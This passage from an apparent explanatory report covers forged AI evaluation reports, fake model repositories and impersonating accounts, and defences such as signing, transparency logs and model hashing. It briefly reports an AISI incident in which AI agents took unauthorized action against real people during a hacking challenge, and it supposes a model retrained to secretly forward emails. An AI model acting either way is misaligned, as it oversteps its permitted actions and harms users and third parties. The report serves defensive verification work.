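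The evidence about the likes is good, but HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads. The figure of 244,000 in 18 hours may be inflated, because it is nearly four a second for a project from an unknown account, and a program can download the same file repeatedly. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless reported that the malware had gone to more than 240,000 computers. That number would be too high even if every download had been genuine, because some people would have used Macs and others would never have run the script. Nobody has published a count of the victims.

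The inflated numbers were part of the deception, because people assume that one of 244,000 users would have noticed a problem. Hugging Face removed the project after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer found six more projects with nearly the same script under another account, including one named after DeepSeek's V4 model.

### False organization accounts

Attackers can also register an account in a real organization's name. In 2023 a security researcher who writes as 5stars217 (2023) created Hugging Face accounts for well-known companies that didn't have one. The researcher expected the names to make test models look somewhat more credible, but employees of those companies found the accounts, assumed they were official and asked to join. As administrator, the researcher could then read and change any model the employees uploaded, including private ones. PromptRiskDB's *Impersonation*, a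 page in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this as an exercise, not a real attack.

Hugging Face had a "verified" badge for organizations, which depended on a matching email domain. The researcher didn't notice it for most of the project, and its absence didn't seem to deter anyone. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), a follow-up by the same researcher, reported that any user could still create an organization under any unused name and invite a company's staff to it. Hugging Face sent the invitations from its own email address, so they would have passed checks on the sender's domain.

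Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists false accounts that criminals or pranksters created in the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and others. Several of them hosted models containing malicious code. Protect AI sells a scanner for such models, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but it published some of the code it found. It also pointed out that software that downloads a model automatically cannot check whether the account has a verification badge.

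If an evaluator has never used Hugging Face, a stranger could register its name there and publish test results under it. Registering the name first is free and takes a few minutes, but it wouldn't stop someone from using a similar name, such as "Open-OSS" for OpenAI.

### Has anyone forged an institute's finding?

Web and news searches turn up no forged finding in the name of METR, AISI or CAISI as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that there are none. If a salesperson emailed a fake CAISI report to one hospital, the public would hear about it only if the hospital found out and was willing to admit it. Forgers who want a large audience also have better names to borrow, since far more people have heard of OpenAI than of METR. (The opposite mistake has happened: Daily News' *Fictional Tweet Claims UK AISI Evaluated Next-Gen AI Models*, an apparently machine-written page, dismisses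 what seems to be a real AISI evaluation as fiction.)

Attackers can still forge such a finding in many ways, and they have already used some of them on AI developers' documents and test scores.

| Forgery | What the attacker needs | Known case involving AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented document | Genuine ones to imitate | Fake Anthropic blog post, April 2026 |
| Genuine report with a number changed | A PDF editor | None |
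| Genuine document attached to another model | A copy of the document | Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 |
| Outdated report shown as current | A link to the old report | None known to be deliberate |
| False "leak" | A chart and a social media account | DeepSeek V4 results, early 2026 |
| False statement from a hijacked account | Control of the account | None |

### An invented report

CAISI and AISI publish enough reports for anyone to copy their layout and vocabulary, and a language model can write 20 plausible pages. A hoaxer has already used AI-generated evidence to support a false story about a food delivery company, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

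A forger may not need a convincing web address. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, links to a full technical report on a file-hosting domain that other websites also use. A forged PDF on that domain would look just as official to someone who checked only the start of the address. In May 2025 Willison linked directly to the PDF of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, because the company didn't seem to have a page for it. Readers who are used to reaching genuine documents through direct PDF links have little reason to distrust a forger's link.

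On April 2, 2026, a screenshot of a fake Anthropic blog post titled "We Leaked Nothing" spread on X and Reddit. Anthropic had just exposed internal material twice within a week, including part of Claude Code's source code. In the fake post, the company supposedly confessed that it had fabricated the code and the documents about its unreleased Mythos model and planted them as an April Fools' joke.

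Thompson (2026), in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'*, reported that Anthropic told Lead Stories it had released the code through human error. Anthropic had also sent GitHub a legal demand to remove copies, which would be odd if the leak were a prank. The text calling the leak a prank ended with "Happy April 1st", so its unknown writer may have meant it as satire. But the person who posted it on X presented it as Anthropic's confirmation, and a reader who believed it would have concluded that Mythos didn't exist.

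An invented evaluation would be most likely to fool someone like the hospital's buyer, who has never seen a real one. It would be less likely to fool the developer's own staff, who usually know which institutes have tested their model. The obvious check is to look for the report on the evaluator's site, but a forger can explain its absence by marking it confidential. That would be believable for a report attributed to AISI, which shared most of its results privately for two years. The buyer would then have to ask AISI, which may not want to reveal which models it has tested but can disown a document without doing so.

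### One changed number

Changing a number in a genuine report takes less work than forging a whole one and is harder to spot. Almost everything in the document is true, so even an expert who knows the evaluator's style may notice nothing. Prosecutors say hackers altered some of the anti-doping documents they stole in 2016, but there is no known case of someone doing this to an AI evaluation.

A careless forger will leave contradictions. According to NIST, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. If someone changed "5 out of 7" to "7 out of 7", the claim would contradict the next sentence, where CAISI reported that V4 had cost up to 41% more. A careful forger would change both sentences, but comparing the copy with the original would still expose the changes. This forgery therefore works best on people who received the report by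 email and never looked for the original.

Rerunning the test would expose only a large change to a reported score. The research group Epoch AI checked developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch got 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The gap of 1.2 points is about 0.55 standard errors, which could easily be chance. By the usual convention, a gap has to reach about 1.96 standard errors, here 4.3 points, to count as statistically significant.

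A forger can often change a model's ranking with an edit too small for a rerun to catch. If a forger had raised OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 to 88%, the gap from Epoch's result would have been 3.5 points, still within the margin. But xAI had reported 87.5% for Grok 4, so the change would have moved GPT-5 from behind Grok 4 to ahead of it.

Outsiders can't rerun the tests behind some findings. In July 2026, AISI detected an incident in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge it had set. A forger who changed "10" to "70" would raise the rate from 8% to 57%. A skeptic would need AISI's records to disprove the higher figure, and couldn't dismiss it just for sounding alarming, since the true finding was alarming too.

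### A real report on the wrong model

The makers of the fake Privacy Filter attached a nearly genuine model card to unrelated files. A dishonest reseller could do the same with an institute's report by retraining GLM-5.2 to secretly forward certain emails, then offering it to the hospital with CAISI's assessment of the original model. If the hospital compared the PDF's hash with that of CAISI's copy, checked a signature and phoned CAISI to ask whether the report was real, all three checks would succeed because the report would be genuine.

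This can also happen without dishonesty. A reseller might compress a model to run on cheaper chips and keep quoting the original's safety results, without realizing that compression can change how a model behaves.

An attacker may be able to make a genuine evaluation report point to a different model without altering the report. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a developer deletes or transfers a Hugging Face account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. Any software that fetches the model by name would then get the new one, as would a reader who followed the address in an old evaluation report. Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem but warned that anyone who relied on names alone was still at risk.

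The buyer needs to check the model as well as the document. If the evaluator listed the hash of each model file it tested, the buyer could compare those hashes with the hashes of the files on offer. A developer can also sign its model files. Neither method helps much if the buyer uses the model through a reseller's online service, because the buyer then has no files to examine.

### An old report presented as new

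An accurate report can become misleading after the test it cites is revised. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and models' scores rose, although their ranking stayed broadly similar. A company could therefore compare its own model's score on the corrected test with a rival's score on the old one. Both scores would be genuine, but the comparison would make the company's model look better than it is.

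A reseller could also keep quoting CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model "to date" without saying when it was made. CAISI has since assessed newer Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

An old evaluation result presented as current would fool almost anyone, including journalists and other evaluators. They sometimes repeat old figures by accident, so a seller who gets caught can claim to have missed the update too. A reader can expose the deception by checking the report's date and the versions of the model and test, then looking for newer results on the evaluator's site. However, if the evaluator has left the old page up without a note, the reader may take it as confirmation that the result is current.

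### A false leak

A forged document's absence from the official site is usually suspicious, but a forger can explain it by calling the document a leak that the organization hasn't published yet.

In early 2026, before DeepSeek released V4, a chart of the model's supposed test results spread on X. It gave V4 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, against 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King*, a republished summary of the episode, readers soon noticed a score of 99.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition. They argued that this was impossible because the test is scored out of 120, so one mistake gives 99.2% and no mistakes gives 100%.

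That was a good reason for suspicion but not quite proof. AIME has 30 questions a year, so a total of 120 presumably means the model answers each question four times. A developer that ran each question six times could report 179 out of 180, which rounds to 99.4%.

The stronger evidence came from Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, who said that V4 had not been tested on FrontierMath, although the chart included a FrontierMath score. The forger had made the chart more impressive by adding a test that few people can run, but this also meant that one of those few could deny the result.

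Some of what circulated with the chart was right. The post on X said V4 could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and DeepSeek soon announced that it was testing a model with that capacity. Readers might have taken the announcement as support for the scores too. But the released model scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified when CAISI tested it, almost ten points below the chart. Differences in how people run the test might explain some of that gap, but a score of 74% would have put V4 behind Claude Opus 4.5.

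False leaks are most likely to fool people who want information before its official release, such as investors, reporters and enthusiasts. Waiting for the release would protect them, but they would lose their head start.

### A false statement from a real account

An attacker who controls a verifier's account can post false claims from it without having to imitate the verifier. On January 9, 2024, hackers took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. At 4:11 p.m. they falsely announced that the SEC had approved bitcoin ETFs, funds that hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges. Investors had been expecting a decision, so the claim was easy to believe. The SEC did approve such funds the next day.

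Bitcoin rose within minutes from just below $46,800 to about $47,900, according to SC Media. It fell to $45,100 after the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, announced that the account had been hijacked. The price moved more after the correction (nearly 6%) than after the forged post (about 2.4%). Anyone who knew about the post in advance could have profited from both moves by buying before it appeared and then betting on a fall.

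The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI Arrests Alabama Man in the January 2024 SEC X Hack* (2024) describes how Eric Council Jr. printed a fake ID in the name of a person who had access to the SEC's X account. He used it at a phone shop in Huntsville, Alabama, to get a SIM card for that person's number. He put the card in a new iPhone, received access codes for the X account and passed them to his partners, who wrote the post. He later pleaded guilty and received a 14-month sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*.

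The SEC had made this easier. According to SEC (2024), staff asked X to switch off the account's second login step in July 2023 after they had trouble logging in. It stayed off until after the attack six months later. A passkey or a code from an app on the staff member's own phone probably would have helped, but a texted code wouldn't have, because it would have gone to Council's iPhone.

For 15 minutes nothing official contradicted the post. Staff posted a warning from Gensler's own X account at 4:26 and another from the hijacked account at 4:42. Between those times, the two official accounts disagreed, and readers had no obvious way to tell which one the hackers controlled. The SEC announces its decisions on its website first and uses social media only to repeat them, so anyone who knew this could have checked the site and seen that the approval was missing. But traders who stop to check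 will lose money whenever the news turns out to be true, and many won't take that risk.

Attackers could use an AI evaluator's account in the same way. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. If investors valued the company at $1.75 trillion, for example, a 2.4% rise or fall in the share price would change its value by about $42 billion. Hackers who controlled CAISI's or AISI's account could post that a new Claude model had failed a safety test and that the government was about to block it. Anthropic would deny this at once, but investors would expect it to deny a true report too, so they would need to hear from the evaluator through a channel the hackers didn't control.

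## Publishing a report so that copies can be checked

A verifier can't stop people from copying its reports or altering the copies, but it can give readers something to compare a copy with. It has to do this before a forgery appears, by keeping a complete public list of its reports, signing each file, entering the signature in a public log, and planning for corrections and stolen keys.

### A permanent address and a complete list

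An evaluator should publish every report on a domain that it controls and expects to keep. CAISI's reports are on NIST's website, and only government bodies in the United States can have a .gov address, so a forger can't buy a similar .gov address. AISI loses a comparable advantage when it hosts a PDF at an Amazon storage address.

Organizations change their names, so old addresses have to keep working for readers who follow old links. METR was part of the Alignment Research Center until late 2023, and an address on that center's domain still leads to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results. But if the center let the domain lapse, a stranger could register it and send those readers to a different page.

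Each report also needs an entry in a public list, with its title, number, version, date, status and hash. METR, AISI and NIST keep running lists of what they publish. These lists would be more useful if the publishers promised they were complete. If Bellingcat had listed every video it released, the absence of the Merz video from its site would have been strong evidence that it was fake.

METR does something close to this for its time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI model can complete. As of a May 2026 update, its results page listed three recent models it had published no figure for: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Anyone who saw a chart with a METR time horizon for GPT-5.5 could have checked the page and known that something was wrong.

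A list can cover confidential reports too. AISI could publish a number, a date and a hash for each one without naming the model. A hospital that received a "confidential AISI report" could then check whether the file's hash was on the list. The entry would still reveal that AISI had finished a report that week, which might be too much to disclose if investors were waiting for news of a particular model.

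The published file has to stay the same, byte for byte, or its hash will change. A PDF stays the same, but a web page can change whenever someone edits the site's menu. CAISI publishes some evaluations only as web pages, so it would need to add a PDF or text file before anyone could usefully hash them. A translated report can't match the original's hash either. METR, for example, offers a machine-translated Spanish version of its site, with a warning that it may contain errors. The publisher should state which language version it signs.

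Printing the report's number, version and web address on every page also helps. A forger can copy all three, but a reader who follows the address will reach the genuine report.

### Three ways to sign the file

A DMARC policy protects email from the institute's own domain, but not a PDF that a reseller forwards from another address. To protect the file itself, the institute has to sign it digitally.

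The institute can put the signature inside the PDF. To do this, it gets a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the institute's identity and vouches for its public key. Adobe's PDF reader and some others check the signature automatically and display the signer's name. This suits people who won't install special software, but many web browsers open PDFs without checking signatures. The format also lets people add material after signing, such as comments or a second signature, so the reader's software has to distinguish permitted additions from tampering.

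The institute could instead create its own key, keep it for years and publish the signature as a separate small file. This works for any kind of file, including test data and videos. The reader needs separate software and a reliable copy of the institute's public key, which the institute should post in several places. A thief who copies the private key can sign forgeries until somebody notices.

Sigstore, a set of free tools and services for signing software, avoids keeping a key at all. It works like this:

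1. A staff member logs in to the institute's account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with proof of the login.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account and expires within minutes.
4. The program signs the report, enters the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key.

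The reader can still check the signature years later, because a timestamp shows that the institute signed while the certificate was valid. But a forger can also use Sigstore and get a valid certificate for their own account. The checking program described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the reader to enter the account name and login provider they expect, so the institute has to publish both. It should also sign from a shared account, because the public log would otherwise show an employee's email address.

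| Method | What the reader needs | What a thief needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PDF | A PDF reader that checks signatures | The signing key, or control of a certificate authority | Covers only PDFs |
| Long-lived key | Checking software and the institute's public key | The private key | One theft casts doubt on every report |
| Sigstore | Checking software and the institute's account name | Control of the account | Relies on outside services |

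Sigstore is probably the best choice for an evaluator that already protects its logins well. METR's central login accepts only FIDO2, so if METR used it for Sigstore, an impostor would have to get past FIDO2 to forge METR's signature. A long-lived key on an offline device would still work if every online account were lost, but staff would have to guard it for years and hand it over safely when people left. An institute can also use two methods, such as a signed PDF for the hospital's buyer and a Sigstore signature for software.

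None of this helps if the institute signs the wrong file. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers slipped malicious code into an update before the company signed it, so they didn't need its key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a framework from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, mistakenly cites the attack as an example of what a leaked key can do. Someone who can edit an evaluator's final draft could likewise alter the report before the institute signs it. A second person should compare the PDF with the test results immediately before it is signed.

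### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record that people can add entries to, but in which nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected. Most use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash called the root.

Suppose a log has four entries. The log's software hashes each entry to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes these in pairs to get *e* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *f* = *H*(*c*, *d*), and hashes *e* and *f* together to get the root, *r* = *H*(*e*, *f*). The log's operator signs and publishes *r*. Changing any entry would change its hash, the hash of its pair, and the root.

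A reader who has the third entry can confirm that it is in the log without downloading the others. The reader computes *c* from the entry and needs only *d* and *e* from the log. Hashing *c* with *d* gives *f*, and hashing *e* with *f* should give the published root. The hashes *d* and *e* are called an inclusion proof.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of every entry's hash would take about 34 million bytes. A proof for a log with a billion entries would need 30 hashes.

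The institute should store the proof next to the report. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the service returns a proof when someone adds an entry, and it periodically closes its current log and opens a new one. A reader in 2036 may find it hard to get a fresh proof from the 2026 log, but can still check a saved one.

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show the forged entry only to the hospital. Independent organizations called witnesses can prevent this. A witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree contains all of the old one. If the hospital's software accepts only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator would need their help to deceive the hospital. Sigstore was still planning to add witnesses when it released the second version of its log, so Google's earlier description of such split views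 as impossible with Sigstore was too strong.

### How a reader would notice a secret report

A thief who steals an institute's key can put a valid signature on a glowing review of a bad model. But if readers' software rejects any report without an inclusion proof, the thief also has to enter the signature in the public log, where the institute can see it. Sigsum, a logging project for people who use long-lived keys, is designed so that every signature a reader accepts has to appear in a log.

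Outsiders can also check the log. If the institute promises to list every report it signs, and the log has 41 signatures under its key while the list has 40 reports, anyone can ask about the missing one. Someone who stole the key may have made the extra signature, or the institute may have privately given a developer a favorable letter, which outsiders would also want to know about. The log contains hashes instead of documents, so they would learn that a signed document existed but not what it said.

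*Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, warns that a log loses much of its security benefit if nobody monitors new entries. The company has improved a free program that checks Sigstore's log for unexpected uses of an account. An institute could run it every hour and send the alerts to two people.

Even then, the log would only reveal the theft, and perhaps too late. The false SEC post moved the price of bitcoin within minutes, so an hourly check would not have helped anyone who traded on the post. Social media posts don't carry these signatures anyway.

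### One report, from file to checked copy

Suppose the Larkfield Institute, a fictional evaluator, finds that an email assistant resists 62.4% of hidden-instruction attacks. It publishes the result as report 14, version 1, and signs it with a long-lived RSA key. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but this example uses small numbers to make the steps easy to follow. The modulus is *n* = 61 × 53 = 3233, the public exponent is *e* = 17, and the private exponent is *d* = 2753.

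1. Larkfield hashes the PDF. Say the result is 2790.
2. It computes the signature, 2790<sup>2753</sup> mod 3233 = 65.
3. It enters the hash and signature in a log with 1,048,576 entries and receives a proof of 20 hashes.
4. It publishes the PDF, signature and proof, and adds the report to its public list.

A reseller sends all three files to the hospital. The buyer's software hashes the PDF and gets 2790. It then computes 65<sup>17</sup> mod 3233, which is also 2790, so the signature is valid. Next, it uses the 20 hashes to compute the log's root, which matches the published one. The buyer then finds the PDF's hash on Larkfield's list, where version 1 is still current.

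If the reseller had changed 62.4% to 92.4%, the PDF would have a different hash, say 1408. The signature would still give 2790, so the check would fail. The log proof would fail too, because a tree that starts from 1408 leads to a different root. The reseller could forge a new signature in seconds by factoring 3233, but real keys use numbers too large to factor in practice.

A more determined forger could replace the signature as well:

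| Check | Genuine copy | Score changed, old signature kept | Score changed, signed with forger's key | Score changed, signed with stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature fits the file | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Key is Larkfield's | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Entry is in the log | Pass | Fail | Pass, if the forger logged it | Pass, if the forger logged it |
| Hash is on Larkfield's list | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

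Comparing the hash with the list catches all three forgeries and is the easiest check. The signature and log matter most when the list is missing or false, since Larkfield might have closed by the time someone finds the PDF, or an intruder might control its website. An intruder who also had the key could add the forgery to the list, and then all four checks would pass. Larkfield's staff could still discover the forgery by finding a log entry they hadn't made.

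### Charts, videos and screenshots

Many people see an evaluator's chart on social media without opening the report. Content Credentials are signed records stored inside an image, video or audio file, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The publisher's software hashes the picture, records who made it and how it was edited, and signs that record. If someone changes a bar in the chart without updating the credentials, the hash no longer matches.

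A screenshot easily defeats this because it creates a new image without the original file's credentials. Many social media sites also strip credentials when they compress an upload. The viewer gets no warning that the credentials were removed, and most other charts don't have them either.

Publishers can add an invisible watermark to a chart, which may survive a screenshot, or keep a database of image "fingerprints" that finds the original from a similar picture. Both help readers find the original chart, but neither can confirm that every digit is the same. A fingerprint that still matches after compression may also match after someone changes a 3 to an 8, so the reader has to compare the copy with the original by eye.

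In their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI credited the charts in captions, which a cropped screenshot leaves out. Putting the report's number and address inside the chart, near the data, would take little effort, and most screenshots would include them.

### Correcting or withdrawing a report

If an institute replaces a PDF without notice, genuine copies of the old version look forged. Each version should therefore keep its own address and hash, and the report's main page should link to the newest. A short note should explain what changed, as Anthropic's changelog did for its June 2026 system card.

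METR has been careful to distinguish between versions of its reviews. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR told readers to use the original, and each version has an appendix on the differences. For a review in March, METR (2026) labeled two versions with the dates of the Anthropic drafts they covered, February 11 and March 3.

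METR's time-horizon page also has a dated list of updates, so readers can easily check whether a copied result is still current. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. It had added Claude Opus 4.6 only 11 days earlier, so a journalist who copied that result before the correction may have an outdated figure.

The Kimi K3 assessment is less helpful. UK AISI and CAISI released it on July 23 and updated it on August 12 without explaining the change. The updated page still describes the model's planned release "by July 27" as a future event. A reader who finds a difference between a July copy and the current page can't tell whether the difference is a correction or tampering.

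Withdrawing a report doesn't invalidate its signature, so a reseller can keep sending out a withdrawn report that passes a check of only the signature and log. Readers also need to know the report's current status. An institute could publish a signed status list every week with an expiry date, so that nobody could pass off an old list as current. It should keep the page for a withdrawn report and state the reason there. If it deleted such pages, a forger could claim that an invented report had no page because it had been withdrawn.

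### Recovering from a stolen key

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers around the world relied on its certificates to identify websites, and some of its customers used them to sign documents with the legal force of a handwritten signature. In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue at least 531 false certificates. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack in *Black Tulip*, a report for the security company Fox-IT.

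The intruder broke into DigiNotar's network on June 17, reached the certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar found out on July 19, when staff repaired a routine test that compared certificates with the company's records. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for Google's domain, which attackers used to impersonate Google to about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. That certificate came to public attention on August 28, when a Gmail user posted a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's certificates.

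DigiNotar kept its private keys in a special hardware device, but an intruder who controlled the servers that sent requests to the device could use any active key without copying it. A device that requires someone to press a button for each signature would have made this much harder. An evaluator that signs two reports a month could easily work that way.

DigiNotar's logs were on the servers the intruder had taken over, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. They also couldn't rule out further false certificates, some of which might have looked the same as genuine ones. On September 1 DigiNotar switched from rejecting certificates on a list of bad ones to approving only those on a list of known good ones. The Dutch government withdrew its trust two days later. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20, and by early November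 it had lost nearly all its public certificates, including the ones for signing documents.

If someone steals an evaluator's signing key, readers can't rely on the signature alone to authenticate its old reports, because the thief could sign a forgery and date it last year. A public log would help, because the thief can't insert an entry among last year's without changing the log's tree. Readers could therefore still trust any report that the evaluator had logged before the theft.

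The institute can prepare by creating a second key, used only for emergencies, and keeping it offline in a safe. It should publish the matching public key in advance. After a theft it would then:

1. Stop signing, and preserve the affected machines as evidence.
2. Use the emergency key to sign a notice that cancels the stolen key and names its replacement.
3. Give a cutoff date, after which readers should reject anything the old key signed. The date should be that of the first sign of a break-in, which for DigiNotar was June 17, not July 10.
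4. List the hashes of any genuine reports from after the cutoff, and sign them again with the new key.

Sigstore leaves no lasting key to cancel, but a thief who took over the institute's account could have signed something during the break-in. The log would show when, and the institute would have to tell readers which entries to reject, because ordinary checking software would otherwise keep accepting them.

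### What a valid signature doesn't show

A signed claim can still be wrong, so CoSAI's framework goes too far when it says that if a signature is valid, "consumers can believe the information contained in the attestation". The framework itself says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or fairness.

In the risk report that METR reviewed in May, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the report's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, though it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. If Anthropic had signed the report, readers could have used the signature to check that their copy matched the original, but the original would still have contained the miscounted answer.

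Readers might question a choice made in a report even when it contains no clear error. METR (2026) calculated that capping the length of its test tasks at eight hours would reduce its main time-horizon estimates by 10–15%. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so a skeptic can try other choices. The code and data are more useful than a signature for judging whether a figure is right.

Readers may not check signatures. People joined the fake company accounts on Hugging Face even though the accounts had no verification badge, and looking for a badge is far easier than running a program to check a signature. Software could check signatures automatically. For example, a hospital's purchasing system could reject any evaluation report without a valid signature from an approved evaluator. Somebody would still have to choose the approved evaluators, and staff would have to avoid making exceptions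 for a supplier in a hurry.

### What evaluators and developers do in 2026

METR, AISI, CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish reports on sites they control, but none appears to include a hash or digital signature with its reports. A reader who wants to check a copy has to find the original and compare the two.

The tools already exist, mostly because companies built them to sign model files. NVIDIA has signed every model in its own catalog since March 2025. Google, which helped write the signing software, plans to extend it to information about models, "such as model cards and evaluation results". CoSAI set up a group to work on this and approved its framework in September 2025.

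In CoSAI's proposed format, a signed record could state that model X has property P, according to organization A. The property could be a test score, and the record could include the whole model card. An evaluator could sign a separate record about a developer's model without the developer's permission. CoSAI suggests that signing would make developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This seems wrong, since a signature that proves which model a company released could help an injured customer sue the company.

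Evaluators would also have to agree on what a signed score should include. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A record that gave only "10%" would omit the limit, so software might compare it with another model's score from a test with a much higher one.

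## Proving which model was tested and that the test was run

A signed report doesn't show that the reader is using the model it names, or that the evaluator ran the test. A hospital that buys "GLM-5.2" from a reseller has to check whether it is getting the model that CAISI tested. That is fairly easy if the hospital can download the model files and much harder if the model runs on the reseller's servers.

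### Signing a model's files

A downloadable model is a folder of files. The largest hold its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Others hold its settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for signing the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

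1. The publisher's program hashes every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

The publisher can sign with a certificate, a plain key or Sigstore.

CoSAI says one signature should cover all the files, because if the publisher signed each one separately, users would have to check many signatures and files from different versions could get mixed together. The manifest still has a hash for each file, so someone who needs only part of the folder can check only that part. A program can also combine the hashes into a single root hash. If CAISI printed this 64-character hash in its report, it would identify exactly which files CAISI had tested.

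NVIDIA already signs the models it publishes in its catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs a free program that compares them. In the instructions, the user downloads the certificate from the same catalog as the model, so an intruder who controlled the catalog might be able to replace all three. A careful user would get the certificate once, confirm it some other way and keep it for later checks.

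The catalog also shows a "signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature confirms that NVIDIA published those files, but the user still has to trust that NVIDIA copied or converted Meta's model correctly.

Google's Kaggle, another site that hosts models, has tried automatically signing models on upload, under the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls this an experiment and describes a prototype, so Kaggle is weaker evidence of adoption than NVIDIA's catalog. OpenSSF says these signatures end the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account, but users still have to read the name carefully, since the makers of the fake OpenAI model could have signed it as "Open-OSS".

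A hash also can't show how much two models differ. Compressing a model changes its hash, just as retraining it to leak email would. From a mismatched hash, the hospital would learn only that CAISI's results might not apply, and somebody would have to test the new version to find out.

### Substitution and silent updates

Many customers never receive a model's files. They send prompts through an API, which lets their software use a model on someone else's servers. The provider could answer with a different model from the one it advertises, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls model substitution. A provider might do this to save money, because a smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantized copy of the advertised model, which stores each weight with fewer digits. It might also switch models to cope with heavy demand.

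Some resellers seem to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models across three popular services, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three services.

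The failed checks are good evidence of substitution but not proof, as the researchers say, and three services can't represent the whole market. The results should still worry anyone who relies on outside evaluations, because a researcher who used one of these services could, in good faith, publish and sign a safety finding about the wrong model. On safety tests, some unofficial versions scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official model, and others scored lower.

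Even an honest provider may change a model without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes using log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely each possible next token was. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model addresses and asked for one token back. Because log probabilities always vary slightly, they counted only jumps far outside the normal range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. Tracking one address this way for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

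That works out to 0.86 changes per address per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a model would have about a 35% chance of changing within six months of an evaluation. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at 19 OpenAI addresses, but more than two a year per address at Fireworks, a hosting company. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software on the server. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

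### Testing a model from its answers

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the working addresses they checked on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, an auditor has to work from the text alone.

Simple tests often fail to show which model is running. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish a model's writing from that of its quantized copy, but the programs did no better than chance, at about 50% accuracy. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable, because a provider can secretly instruct it to give another name. Benchmarks may not help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and a quantized copy scored 77.8%.

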